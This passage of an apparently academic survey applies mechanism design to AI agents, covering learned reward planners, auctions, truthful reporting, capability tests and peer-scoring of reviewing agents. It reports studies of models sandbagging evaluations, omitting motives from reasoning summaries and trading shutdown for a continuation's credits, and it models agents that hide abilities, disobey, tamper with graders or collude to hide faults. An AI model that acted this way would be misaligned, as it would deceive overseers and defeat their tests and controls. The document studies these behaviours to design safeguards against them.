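These guarantees require agents whose regret has a known upper bound. Some learning algorithms have a proven bound, such as counterfactual regret minimization, a method for games with hidden information, but a language model that reads a description of the game does not.

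### Designers that learn the payments

A designer may not know the right payments in advance and may have to learn them. In Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, a planner watches two learners and adds up to 3 to each one's reward or subtracts up to 3. Its aim is to raise V, the total of the original rewards. Its payments aren't part of V, so they affect V only by changing what the learners do next. The planner therefore predicts each learner's next update and chooses payments to increase

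V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where θ_i is the number that sets agent i's probability of cooperating and Δθ_i is its next change, which depends on the payments. Both learners started with a 25% chance of cooperating and played 4,000 rounds. The experimenters then switched off the planner and let the learners play another 4,000. The table gives the average probability that both cooperate over ten runs.

| Game | No planner | With planner | After the planner is switched off |
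|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt because it is an equilibrium there. It isn't one in the prisoner's dilemma, or in Chicken, where each agent wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. The planner has to stay in these games, but it eventually seldom has to act, because it rewards cooperation while cooperation is rare and switches to punishing defection once defection is rare.

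The planner did much worse when it had to estimate values from samples of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 98.7% to 61.3%, and the average extra reward or punishment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. When the planner could only move rewards from one learner to the other, cooperation in the stag hunt fell to 69% on average, with large differences between runs.

*Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the agents reach equilibrium instead of modelling how they learn. This assumption is more reasonable in two-player zero-sum games, where some algorithms are known to converge. The designer calculates how a small change in rewards would move the equilibrium and adjusts the rewards accordingly. The method also gives agents a small bonus for randomising, which ensures that there is only one equilibrium.

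*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) applies a learned planner to shared resources. It simulates 50 agents in a network, each with about four neighbours. Agents that cooperate pay into local pools, which grow, and the planner decides how to divide each pool among its members. Each agent looks at a random neighbour and is more likely to copy its behaviour if that neighbour earned more; it doesn't maximize anything.

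If every member gets an equal share, free riders earn more than contributors and cooperation falls to nearly zero. If shares are proportional to contributions, about half the agents cooperate. The others run out of resources and can't contribute again. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has everything, reaches about 0.65. In tests of 200 steps on networks with a few highly connected agents, the learned planner brought cooperation close to 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

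In eight training runs without hand-written policies to imitate, the planner reached an average cooperation level of only 5%. When it could imitate three such policies early in training, including one that mixed equal and proportional shares, it reached 94%. Oin and colleagues then replaced the planner with a simpler rule that did almost as well. The rule protects agents with few neighbours from running out, rewards those with a moderate number for contributing, and keeps the most connected from accumulating too much.

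*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) uses a language model as the designer. This coding agent rewrites the prompts, feedback and helper code for a second model, which writes a program to play the games. In Cleanup, ten players must spend time cleaning a river so that apples will grow for everyone to eat. When the coding agent aimed to help the worst-off player, it introduced a cleaning rota. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, the worst-off player's score rose from about −90 to 290, and total output was only 1% lower than when the coding agent aimed for output alone. But one program controls all ten players, so no player can choose to leave the rota. Gallego notes that this cooperation solves a scheduling problem and is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

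### What a language model responds to

When agents A and B are language models, "reward" can refer to three things. The *training reward* shaped the model's habits but is no longer given after training. The *goal in the prompt* is an instruction such as "keep the codebase working", which the model usually tries to follow because training rewarded following instructions. The *points in the prompt*, such as a loss of 2 points for skipping tests, are only described to the model. These three may conflict, for example if a model was trained to finish features quickly but is told to keep the codebase working and that skipping tests loses 2 points.

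To apply game theory to such an agent, we have to treat it as maximizing some payoff. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. In a given setting, the agent's choices are consistent enough for a payoff function to describe them.
2. The same payoff function predicts its choices in other settings.
3. The designer can change that function in a known way by changing the stated rewards.
4. The agent chooses the best action given what it expects the others to do.

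There is some evidence that models choose consistently within one setting. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) offered menus of paid tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. The models consistently preferred more credits to fewer and would give up some credits to do the kinds of tasks they tended to choose. One objection is that we can fit a payoff function to any set of choices if it is allowed to depend on every detail of the wording. GPT-5.6 Sol did respond to such details, treating a copy of itself differently depending on whether the prompt called it a "continuation" or a "fork", although the rest of the description was the same.

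It is more doubtful that preferences carry over to other settings. Perrault and Wilder say that changing how a task is framed, or the role it suggests, can dramatically change what current models do. They expect later models to be more stable, because developers will want agents that can work for long periods with partners whose interests differ from theirs. For now, a designer should measure preferences in the setting where the agents will work, and measure them again if the models change.

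It is also unclear why stated rewards work. Models can't receive the money that economists pay human subjects, and might not want it if they could. They may try to earn points because they are playing a role, or because training taught them to score well on anything that looks like a test. If so, they may behave differently in real work. GLM 5.3 mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation in 19% of its responses in the basic version of the experiment. It mentioned this in only 46% of responses even when the prompt said that it was in an evaluation, so models may often notice a test without saying so. Perrault and Wilder reply that language models constantly infer what people expect of them, and that their behaviour is what matters once they can affect the real world. Researchers could instead train a model to value a fictional currency, but nobody yet knows whether this would predict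 behaviour elsewhere better than stated rewards do.

Even a model with stable preferences may choose badly. GPT-4o's trouble finding the better equilibrium in *CoopEval*'s stag hunt could mean that it didn't care about the points or that it couldn't work out how to get them. A designer can tell these explanations apart by first asking the model to choose between two guaranteed amounts of points, with no other agent involved.

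In practice, a designer can rely on a weaker claim than the four premises together. In the setting where the agents will work, changing the stated reward must change their choices in the predicted direction and by roughly the predicted amount. The designer can test this directly and add a margin to the payments to cover any error.

### Self-interest or concern for others

If a model gives up credits so that another model gets more, it may care about the other model, or it may expect something in return. Perrault and Wilder propose experiments to tell these explanations apart. In each, the experimenter changes one part of the situation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Some results favour one explanation, while others fit both.

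| What the experimenter changes | If the model's behaviour changes | If it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Whether future partners will see its choice | It cooperates partly for its reputation | Reputation is probably not the reason |
| A label for the partner that doesn't affect what the model could gain | It cares more about some partners than others | We learn nothing |
| A fact about the partner that does affect what the model could gain | Either explanation is possible | Self-interest is probably not the reason |

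The experimenter can also replace credits with preferred tasks. Credits might be useful to the model later, but it is unlikely to gain anything from giving a partner more pleasant work in a single encounter.

In Perrault and Wilder's simulation, each model must earn credits to pay 10 per round for its computing, and is shut down if its balance falls below zero. GPT-5.6 Sol valued a partner's credits as much as its own if the prompt described the partner as its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals. It often accepted shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never for a fork or any other partner. It was more generous with credits and tasks when future partners would see its choices. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it cares about partners it sees as close to itself and cooperates with others mainly out of self-interest. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly.

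Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every partner's credits as much as its own and accepted shutdown so its partner could continue. Making its choices public had little effect, which suggests it wasn't acting for its reputation. It was less protective of a partner that spent its spare credits on video games.

Perrault and Wilder also told the models that their scores would be averaged over many simulated runs. Cooperating with copies of oneself is a good strategy in this case, because copies are likely to make the same choice. Only Fable began to favour its copies' credits over those of other models. The other two models mostly maximized their own immediate credits.

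The "continuation" result can also be read as self-interest, because a model may regard the continuation it gives credits to as itself. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that models may not distinguish strictly between themselves and others, but their diagram of causes still separates the two. They also compared the models' choices with their written reasoning, and in several settings the summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning barely mentioned the motive that its behaviour suggested. Asking a model why it cooperated therefore can't replace these experiments.

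A designer needs to know whether the agents will value each other's payoffs, because selfish agents and agents that care about each other respond differently to the same rewards. Suppose A and B each value the other's payoff as much as their own. In the tests game, writing tests lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 2, so A will write them without any charge. But the same concern for each other makes the scheme that rewards two reviewing agents for reporting each other's faults fail. Reporting raises the reviewer's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 2, so both keep quiet and the designer learns nothing about their faults.

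## Agents whose goals and abilities are unknown

A designer can test what an agent wants and what it can do, but an agent that expects the results to affect its treatment may have a reason to distort them. In mechanism design, the designer tries to choose rules under which agents don't benefit from distortion. The simplest example is an auction.

### Two bids for a compute slot

Agents A and B both want the same hour on a shared machine. The hour is worth 5 to A and 8 to B. The designer wants to give it to the agent that values it more, but knows neither number. If the hour is free, both agents will claim a high value. If the winner pays its own bid, B will try to bid just above A's bid, and may guess too low and lose.

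In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If both agents bid their true values, B wins, pays 5 and gains 3. B's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it gains 3 with any bid above 5 and loses the slot with any bid below 5. A could win only by bidding more than 8, and would then pay 8 for something worth 5 to it. Whatever the other agent bids, a truthful bidder wins when the price is below its value and loses when the price is above it. No other bid does better, and some do worse. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if honesty is dominant in this sense.

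The price of 5 is what the slot would have been worth to A, so B pays for the loss it causes A. B's gain of 3 is also its difference reward, because the slot yields 8 with B present and 5 without it.

The auction still has bad Nash equilibria. If A bids 9 and B bids 0, A gets the slot for free, and B would have to pay 9 to win it instead. Both bids are dominated. The agents could also collude, with A bidding 0 and B giving A part of the 5 that B saves.

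Language models don't always find the truthful bid. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compares a sealed-bid second-price auction with an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay in. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were whole numbers from 0 to 49. If everybody plays well, the same bidder wins the slot at essentially the same price in both. The table gives the average difference between bid and value.

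| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Human subjects usually err in the other direction and bid too much. The clock didn't tell bidders when others had left, so it gave them no extra information, but it does make the right choice easier to see. While the price is below its value, a bidder can't lose anything by staying in and is certain to get nothing if it leaves. Economists call a mechanism *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where an agent could depart from the right strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

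Zhu and colleagues chose older models that still made mistakes, and note that models already close to truthful play have little to gain from a better format. The choice of model can matter more than the rules. In a small test in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 runs of a strategy-proof mechanism, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in one of 30.

### Two impossibility theorems

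Auctions work because agents can pay. Suppose instead that five agents vote, without payments, on whether they will all use database X, Y or Z, and that X wins ties. Two vote for X and two for Y. The fifth likes Z best, then Y, then X. If it votes honestly for Z, X and Y tie and X wins. If it votes for Y, Y wins, so it does better by misreporting its preference.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that changing the voting rule can't solve this problem. If at least three outcomes are possible, agents may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance, then the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one particular agent always gets its favourite.

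The designer can avoid this problem when agents' possible rankings are limited. In an auction, every agent prefers paying less to paying more, and that restriction is enough. Sometimes the options themselves limit the rankings. Suppose three agents share a service, their ideal timeouts are 10, 20 and 60 seconds, and each prefers a timeout closer to its ideal. If the designer uses the middle of the three reported timeouts, the agent that wants 60 can change the result only by reporting less than 20, which moves the timeout further from 60.

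School matching restricts preferences in another way, because each student cares only about its own place. Zhu and colleagues tested *deferred acceptance*, a matching rule that is strategy-proof for the students, but all four models misreported their preferences. Adding a short explanation that a rejected application only moves on to the student's next choice reduced the average error in the rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%.

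When an agent already owns the slot, payments that make honest reporting worthwhile can require outside money. Suppose A owns the slot and values it at 5, and B wants to buy it and values it at 8. To remove B's reason to understate its value, the designer charges B the 5 that A reports, so the price does not depend on B's own report. To remove A's reason to overstate its value, the designer pays A the 8 that B reports. Somebody else must supply the missing 3. The trade creates a gain of 3, and each agent must receive all of it to have a reason to report honestly. Holmstrom's partners have the same problem with their output.

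Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no better scheme can avoid the shortfall. Their theorem, as stated in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), covers one buyer and one seller whose private values are independent and whose ranges of possible values overlap. No mechanism can at once make them trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, make honesty an equilibrium, leave neither expecting to lose by taking part, and run without outside money.

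Agents can lose a substantial share of the possible gains from trade when they don't know each other's values. Suppose A is selling an item to B, each agent's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and they trade at the midpoint whenever the bid is at least the asking price. In the standard equilibrium, A asks for more than its value, B offers less than its value when that value is high enough for a trade to be possible, and they trade only if B's value is at least 2.5 above A's. With values of 5 and 8 they trade at 6. With values of 5 and 7 they don't trade, although both could have gained. On average they get about 84% of the possible gains.

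The usual solution is to allow outside money. If the payments are training reward, the designer can add the missing 3 without anyone having to fund it. If the agents have different principals and the payments are real money, someone has to fund them. Aldridge lists other options, including forcing agents to take part and giving up some trades. In a large market, the designer may have to cancel only the least valuable trade, but in a market of two agents that could be the only trade.

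Giving up truthfulness, another option on Aldridge's list, doesn't help. Aldridge's example is a posted price, but a posted price of 6 is already truthful, since each agent just says whether it wants to trade at 6. It sacrifices efficiency instead, because agents with values of 2 and 5 won't trade. More generally, the revelation principle implies that a designer never gains by allowing lies in equilibrium.

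### The revelation principle

The revelation principle holds because any mechanism with an equilibrium in which agents bid less than their true values can be replaced by one in which they report those values. The new mechanism then places the bid that each agent would have made in the old one. If an agent could gain by misreporting its value, it could have gained in the old mechanism by making the bid that the false report produces, so the old behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and the outcome is the same.

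In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) lists what this construction requires: the equilibrium, which is hard to compute; the payoffs and beliefs behind it; a trusted party to run the mechanism; and a way for agents to report everything relevant. Dube argues that AI agents can now supply these, because a person describes what they want to a *proxy*, a program that then acts for them. This raises the question of whether the person should be honest with the proxy.

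Suppose a principal values a slot at 8, a rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the principal's proxy bids whatever value the principal reports. In a second-price auction, the principal does best by reporting 8. If the winner pays its own bid instead, an honest report earns nothing, because the price equals the value. Reporting 4 wins 40% of the time and gains 4 per win, for an average of 1.6.

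Dube proves that the most a principal can gain by lying to its proxy is the difference in payoff between the best action any report could trigger and the action the honest report triggers. Honesty is therefore best only if no other report would make the proxy do better for its principal. Safety limits can make lying worthwhile. Suppose the winner of an auction pays its own bid, and a rule caps the proxy's bid at 40% of the reported value. A principal whose true value is 8 would ideally bid 4, but an honest report leads to a bid of 3.2, so the principal does better by reporting 10. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers, and honest reports did worse than inflated ones on all of them.

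### Abilities that agents can hide but not fake

In an auction, the designer is missing one number about each agent and decides the outcome. An AI agent also acts on its own after reporting to the designer. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops a framework for this case, in which an agent's *type*, t, has four private parts.

| Part of the type | Meaning | Example: an agent that looks for security flaws |
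|---|---|---|
| A[t] | The actions it is able to take | It can repair a flaw as well as report one |
| u[t] | Its payoff from each action in each situation | It prefers large rewrites to small repairs |
| h[t] | Its beliefs about the situation | It thinks the code probably has a flaw |
| π[t] | The information it will receive before acting | It will find the flaw if there is one |

When there are several agents, an agent's beliefs also cover the other agents' types, what those agents believe about everyone's types, and so on.

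Inspecting an agent won't fully reveal its goals and abilities. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give three reasons why a supervisor, even one that is itself a language model, lacks information about the agents under it. Each agent has read material that the supervisor hasn't. Nobody can easily work out an agent's behaviour from its parameters. An agent's explanation may also leave out the reasoning that led to its decision.

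Ordinary mechanism design lets any type claim to be any other. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. An agent that can repair flaws can fail a repair test on purpose, while an agent that can't repair them has no way to pass. They write t ⊵ t̂ if type t can support every claim that type t̂ can, so the types that t may claim to be are

C(t) = {t̂ : t ⊵ t̂}

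This assumption depends on the quality of the test. An agent that saw the answers during training, or that can tamper with the grader, could pass without having the ability.

The agent first reports a type. In practice, the report may be a test score or the agent's record during a trial period. The designer replies with a plan for what to do in each case. The agent then receives its private information and chooses any action it is able to take. It gets its own payoff plus a reward from the designer, which can depend on its report and its action.

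The designer therefore has to secure both honesty and obedience, and checking them separately isn't enough. Suppose a coding agent is either strong or weak. Both kinds can patch a bug. Only a strong agent can rewrite the faulty module, or use the machine for a job of its own that is worth 5 to it. An agent that says it is strong gets 2 for rewriting the module, and loses 10 if it runs its own job. An agent that says it is weak gets 1 for patching. The designer sets no penalty for running a private job in this case, since a weak agent couldn't run one. A strong agent then has these payoffs:

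| | Does as asked | Runs its own job |
|---|---|---|
| **Says it is strong** | 2 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| **Says it is weak** | 1 | 5 |

The strong agent would lose if it only lied or only disobeyed, but it gains by lying and then disobeying. Applying the penalty to both reports solves this and doesn't hurt a truly weak agent. Bergemann and colleagues generalize this by giving a reward of −∞ to every action outside the plan for the reported type. This amounts to a ban, which the designer must be able to enforce in software.

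A revelation principle holds in this setting. Anything that a mechanism can achieve in equilibrium, however complicated its messages, can also be achieved by one that asks each agent for its type and recommends a plan. Under that mechanism, an agent of type t does at least as well by reporting honestly and obeying as by making any false report in C(t) and then taking any action in A[t]. The proof uses the same replacement argument, which works because an agent that can pose as t̂ could also have sent any message that t̂ could send.

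*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to agents that report and act repeatedly, so that current behaviour can change later permissions. Tian finds that learning an agent's type doesn't in general give the designer the best result if the agent's actions remain hidden.

### Which plans rewards can support

Suppose a coding agent will find out whether a bug is in a library or in the app that uses it. The designer wants it to fix whichever is broken, but can see only which one the agent changed. The agent's own payoffs are:

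| | Fixes the library | Fixes the app |
|---|---|---|
| **Bug in the library** | 1 | 3 |
| **Bug in the app** | 0 | 4 |

Without rewards, the agent always works on the app. A bonus r for fixing the library must be at least 2, or the agent won't fix it when it should. It must also be at most 4, or the agent will fix the library when the app is broken. A bonus of 3 meets both conditions. If the 4 in the table were a 1, the bonus would have to be at least 2 and at most 1, so no bonus would work.

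Bergemann and colleagues turn this into a general test. Write U_t(a, s) for the payoff that type t expects from action a after receiving the private information s. Take any list of pieces of information s₁, …, s_K, let a_k be the action that the designer wants from type t after s_k, and let a_{K+1} be a₁ again. Rewards can make the agent obey if and only if every such cycle satisfies

Σ_k [U_t(a_k, s_k) − U_t(a_{k+1}, s_k)] ≥ 0

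The condition is that the agent would not increase its own total payoff, before rewards, by swapping its assigned actions in a cycle. The designer's rewards cancel out of the sum because the same actions appear on both sides. In the example, the sum is (1 − 3) + (4 − 0) = 2, and with the changed entry it is (1 − 3) + (1 − 0) = −1. Monderer and Tennenholtz's informed agent, which no promise could steer, fails this condition.

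A second condition covers honesty. Let r_t̂ be the rewards that follow a report of t̂, and p_t(s) the probability that type t gives to s. If type t reports t̂ and then does whatever suits it, it expects

G_t(t̂) = Σ_s p_t(s) · max over a′ in A[t] of [U_t(a′, s) + r_t̂(a′)]

The maximum allows for a lie followed by disobedience. For every cycle of types t₁, …, t_K in which each can pose as the next, the rewards must satisfy

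Σ_k [G_{t_k}(t_k) − G_{t_k}(t_{k+1})] ≥ 0

Together the conditions are called *nested cyclical monotonicity*, because the test of honesty uses rewards that already pass the test of obedience. They apply to rewards that depend on the report and the action but not on the situation. A computer can quickly check whether a given plan meets the conditions, but finding the best plan is harder.

The honesty condition imposes no restriction between agents of strictly different ability, because a cycle requires the last type to be able to pose as the first, and a weak agent can't pose as a strong one. The designer can therefore stop a strong agent from hiding its ability by offering a large enough reward for showing it. The condition matters for agents with the same abilities but different goals, since each can pose as the other.

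### Evaluations that an agent can fail on purpose

AI companies often decide how much freedom to give a model based on its scores in tests of dangerous abilities. This gives a model a reason to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A model can behave like this without understanding the situation, because developers who retrain the models they catch misbehaving and keep the rest select for misbehaviour they don't detect.

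In their model of sandbagging, an agent decides how large a change to make to some system. The right size, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent observes it. The designer's loss is the square of the difference between the change and θ. The agent wants a change that is larger than θ by its bias b, but it can't make a change larger than its ability c. The designer can only cap the size of the change, and the cap may depend on the ability the agent shows in a test.

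Suppose first that the designer knows the agent's type and sets a cap k. The cap binds when θ is above k − b. Raising the cap slightly does harm if θ is between k − b and k, because the change is already too large, and helps if θ is between k and 1. These effects balance when k = 1 − b, so the best cap is the smaller of 1 − b and the agent's ability, c.

Here are two pairs of agents. Within each pair, the designer thinks both agents equally likely.

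| | Ability | Bias | Best cap if the type is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1, weaker agent** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Pair 1, stronger agent** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Pair 2, weaker agent** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Pair 2, stronger agent** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In pair 1, the stronger agent is less biased. It has no reason to fail the test, since that would lower its cap from 0.9 to 0.6. The weaker agent would like the higher cap but can't pass. Each agent gets the cap that suits its type, so the designer does as well as if it knew their types.

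In pair 2, the stronger agent is more biased. If the designer sets caps of 0.8 and 0.6, the stronger agent fails the test and gets 0.8, and the designer's average loss is 0.049. If the designer ignores the test and caps both agents at about 0.71, the loss falls to 0.047. If the designer knew the types, it would be 0.042. Bergemann and colleagues prove that whenever bias rises with ability, no set of caps based on test results beats a single cap for everyone.

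If bias rises and then falls as ability increases, the best policy gives one cap to the agents in the middle and a looser one to those that prove themselves most able. If agents are equally able and differ only in bias, tests of ability can't separate them. A single cap then does at least as well as any menu of permitted actions, provided that no agent is too biased. That cap is 1 − √(m² + v), where m and v are the mean and variance of the bias, so it should be tighter when agents are more biased on average or their goals are more uncertain.

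The advice to ignore the test holds only if the designer can offer nothing but caps. In pair 2, the stronger agent's payoff drops by just under 0.1 when its cap falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A bonus of 0.1 for passing the test would therefore make it show its ability, and the weaker agent couldn't collect the bonus. The designer would then get its full-knowledge result in this pair too.

This remedy works only if the agent wants the bonus. Bergemann and colleagues add the designer's reward directly to the payoff of every type, so even a designer that knows nothing else about an agent's goals knows that the agent values the reward, and how much. That assumption may be reasonable while the designer is training the agent, if training makes the agent value reward. A deployed model with unknown goals might not care about any bonus, leaving the designer with only caps.

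### Scoring agents on each other's reports

A designer with several agents can use what one knows to check another. Suppose agents A and B each review a software release that has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, neither finds a fault. If it is unsafe, exactly one of them finds a fault, with equal probability for each. Both agents would rather ship, but the designer wants to ship only if the release is safe.

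An agent that has found a fault knows that the other found nothing. One that has found nothing thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other found nothing too. Because the two types hold different beliefs about the other agent, the designer can score each report by how well it predicts the other one. The score is

2p − Σ p_j²

where p is the probability that the reported type gives to the other agent's actual report, and the sum runs over both possible reports. An agent's average score is highest when its report matches what it really believes. A's scores are:

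| | B reports no fault | B reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports no fault** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **A reports a fault** | 1 | −1 |

If B is honest and A has found nothing, A averages 5/9 by saying so and 3/9 by inventing a fault. If A has found a fault, it gets 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. The designer also subtracts whatever A would gain from shipping, and lets the agents ship only if neither reports a fault. Both agents then do best by being honest, and only safe releases go out.

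Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can bring about any plan the agents can carry out, as long as any two types of an agent hold different beliefs about the other agents. The method doesn't apply in the setting of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which assumes independent values. Bergemann and colleagues' proof holds even if every type can pose as every other, so it doesn't depend on abilities being hard to fake.

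This method depends heavily on large rewards, though. To outweigh differences in what the types want, the designer multiplies the scores by at least M/δ, where M is the largest difference between two types' payoffs from the same outcome and δ is the smallest squared distance between their beliefs. In the release example, the types want the same thing, so any positive factor will do. But if M is 1 and two types' beliefs about a yes-or-no report differ by one percentage point, δ is 0.0002 and the factor is 5,000. An agent that only reads about its points in a prompt may not treat 5,000 points as 5,000 times as important as one. If two types have different goals but the same beliefs about the other agents, no factor is large enough.

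The designer must also know what each type believes about the others. Bergemann and colleagues contrast this requirement with experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, who used a separate expert model to estimate how likely one model's answer was, given another's. Training on these scores restored most of the accuracy that models had lost when trained to deceive. The method worked better when the scored models were larger relative to the expert.

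Honesty is only one equilibrium of the release example. In another, A always reports a fault and B never does, so no release ever ships. Neither agent gains by switching, since A would get 7/9 instead of 1 and B would get −1 instead of 1/9. Collusion is worse because every unsafe release goes out. If both agents agree never to report a fault, each gets 7/9 every time, compared with an average of 6/9 for honesty. An agent that finds a fault would be tempted to break the agreement, but the pair gains if it can enforce it. Bergemann and colleagues leave full implementation, which they say could deter collusion, to later work.

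### Making one agent's reward depend on another's action

Bergemann and colleagues' other device needs no reports from the agents. Two agents both see the right action, θ, and the designer wants each of them to choose it. Agent A prefers θ + b₁ and agent B prefers θ + b₂. The designer doesn't know the biases but does know how they are related: b₂ = f(b₁), where f is continuous and strictly decreasing and f(0) = 0. So if one agent prefers an action above θ, the other prefers one below it.

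In the simplest case, b₂ = −b₁, and the reward formula reduces to a penalty on both agents for the gap between their actions. The designer chooses the size of the penalty. Suppose the biases are 0.4 and −0.4 and the penalty is 4.5 times the square of the gap. Without the penalty, both agents are off by 0.4. With it, A chooses θ + 0.04 and B chooses θ − 0.04, because each wants to stay close to the other and their biases are equal and opposite. The designer can bring both actions as close to θ as desired by increasing the penalty. If f is some other curve, the formula is more complicated, but the gap between the actions still reveals how biased each agent is, and the rewards correct for that bias.

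Bergemann and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is unique for each pair of biases, but they don't claim this for the peer scores. In the simple case, the agents also couldn't hurt the designer by cooperating, because maximizing their joint payoff would move them even closer to θ.

The weak point is the assumed relation between the biases. If the biases are 0.4 and −0.2 and the designer uses the penalty meant for exactly opposite biases, the agents choose θ + 0.13 and θ + 0.07. They nearly agree, and both are wrong by roughly the average of their biases. Two copies of one model are likely to share a bias, but the assumption that f is decreasing rules out any shared bias except zero. If both have a bias of 0.4, they both choose θ + 0.4, agree exactly and incur no penalty.

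## Contracts, mediators and reputation between agents with different principals

The schemes so far rely on a designer who can raise or lower an agent's payoff. Suppose instead that coding agents A and B work for different companies, and neither company lets anyone else set its agent's rewards. The host of their shared codebase can still keep a record of how each agent has behaved, act for agents that ask it to, or enforce agreements the agents make with each other.

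### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood's *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* defines a *delegation game* as two games with the same actions, one with the agents' payoffs and the other with the principals'. Each principal has one agent and leaves every action to it. There is a *control* problem if an agent doesn't act on its principal's preferences, and a *cooperation* problem if the agents don't work well together.

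In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to the car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road. The motorway is the dominant choice, since a car there gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car also takes the motorway, and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes the beach road. Both cars therefore take the motorway and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if one took the beach road. If a passenger wanted the scenic route, there is also a control problem, because the car's payoffs don't match the passenger's preferences.

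Sourbut and colleagues split each problem into alignment and capability, which gives four measures from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Problem | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual alignment** | Control | The agent's payoffs and its principal's, after rescaling both to the same size |
| **Individual capability** | Control | The agent's payoff and the best and worst it could have got, given what the others did |
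| **Collective alignment** | Cooperation | Each agent's payoffs and the group's total, after rescaling |
| **Collective capability** | Cooperation | The group's total and the totals at the worst equilibrium and the best outcome |

Collective alignment is 0 in a zero-sum game and 1 when everyone has the same preferences. With the version of the formula used in the experiments, it is about 0.05 in the tests game and about 0.29 in the two-agent stag hunt.

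Agents can serve their principals perfectly and still produce a bad result. If writing tests lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised the other agent's by 99, both agents would still skip the tests and get 1 each instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in a game of this kind can be almost as large as the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs.

They also bound the principals' loss. Write ŵ for the principals' average payoff and w for the agents', with w\* for the agents' best average, w₀ for their worst equilibrium, and w_ε for the worst they can do if their mistakes are no larger than ε. Then

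ŵ\* − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ_i m̂_i (1 − IA_i) + r\*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R

The first sum covers misalignment between agents and principals. IA_i is agent i's individual alignment, m̂_i is the size of its principal's stakes, and K depends on how we measure distance. The square brackets cover the agents' mistakes and their failure to cooperate, where CC is collective capability and r\* converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. R is zero if the conversion rate is the same for every agent-principal pair. If it isn't, even perfect agents may miss the best total for the principals, because they may give equal weight to a principal with thousands at stake and one with pennies at stake. In the tests game, if the agents share their principals' payoffs and both skip, the bound is 1, which is what each principal loses.

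Strangely, the measures give an agent that writes tests in this game an individual capability of 0, because it gets the lower of its two possible payoffs whatever its partner does. Sourbut and colleagues remark that the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma is defect, and that agents with better ways of cooperating wouldn't be in one. The host's services can change the game so that it is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

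### Four ways out of the prisoner's dilemma

*CoopEval*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares four such services. Its prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the tests game, where each agent gets 2 if both write tests and 1 if both skip. If only one skips, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. None of the services stops an agent from skipping or brings in outside money.

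With *repetition*, the same agents meet again after each round with probability δ. Suppose both write tests until one skips, and then both skip for good. If both keep writing, A expects a total of 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). If A skips now, it gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Writing is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.8, A expects 10 by writing and 7 by skipping. If writing tests lowers the author's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, the condition becomes δ ≥ c/b.

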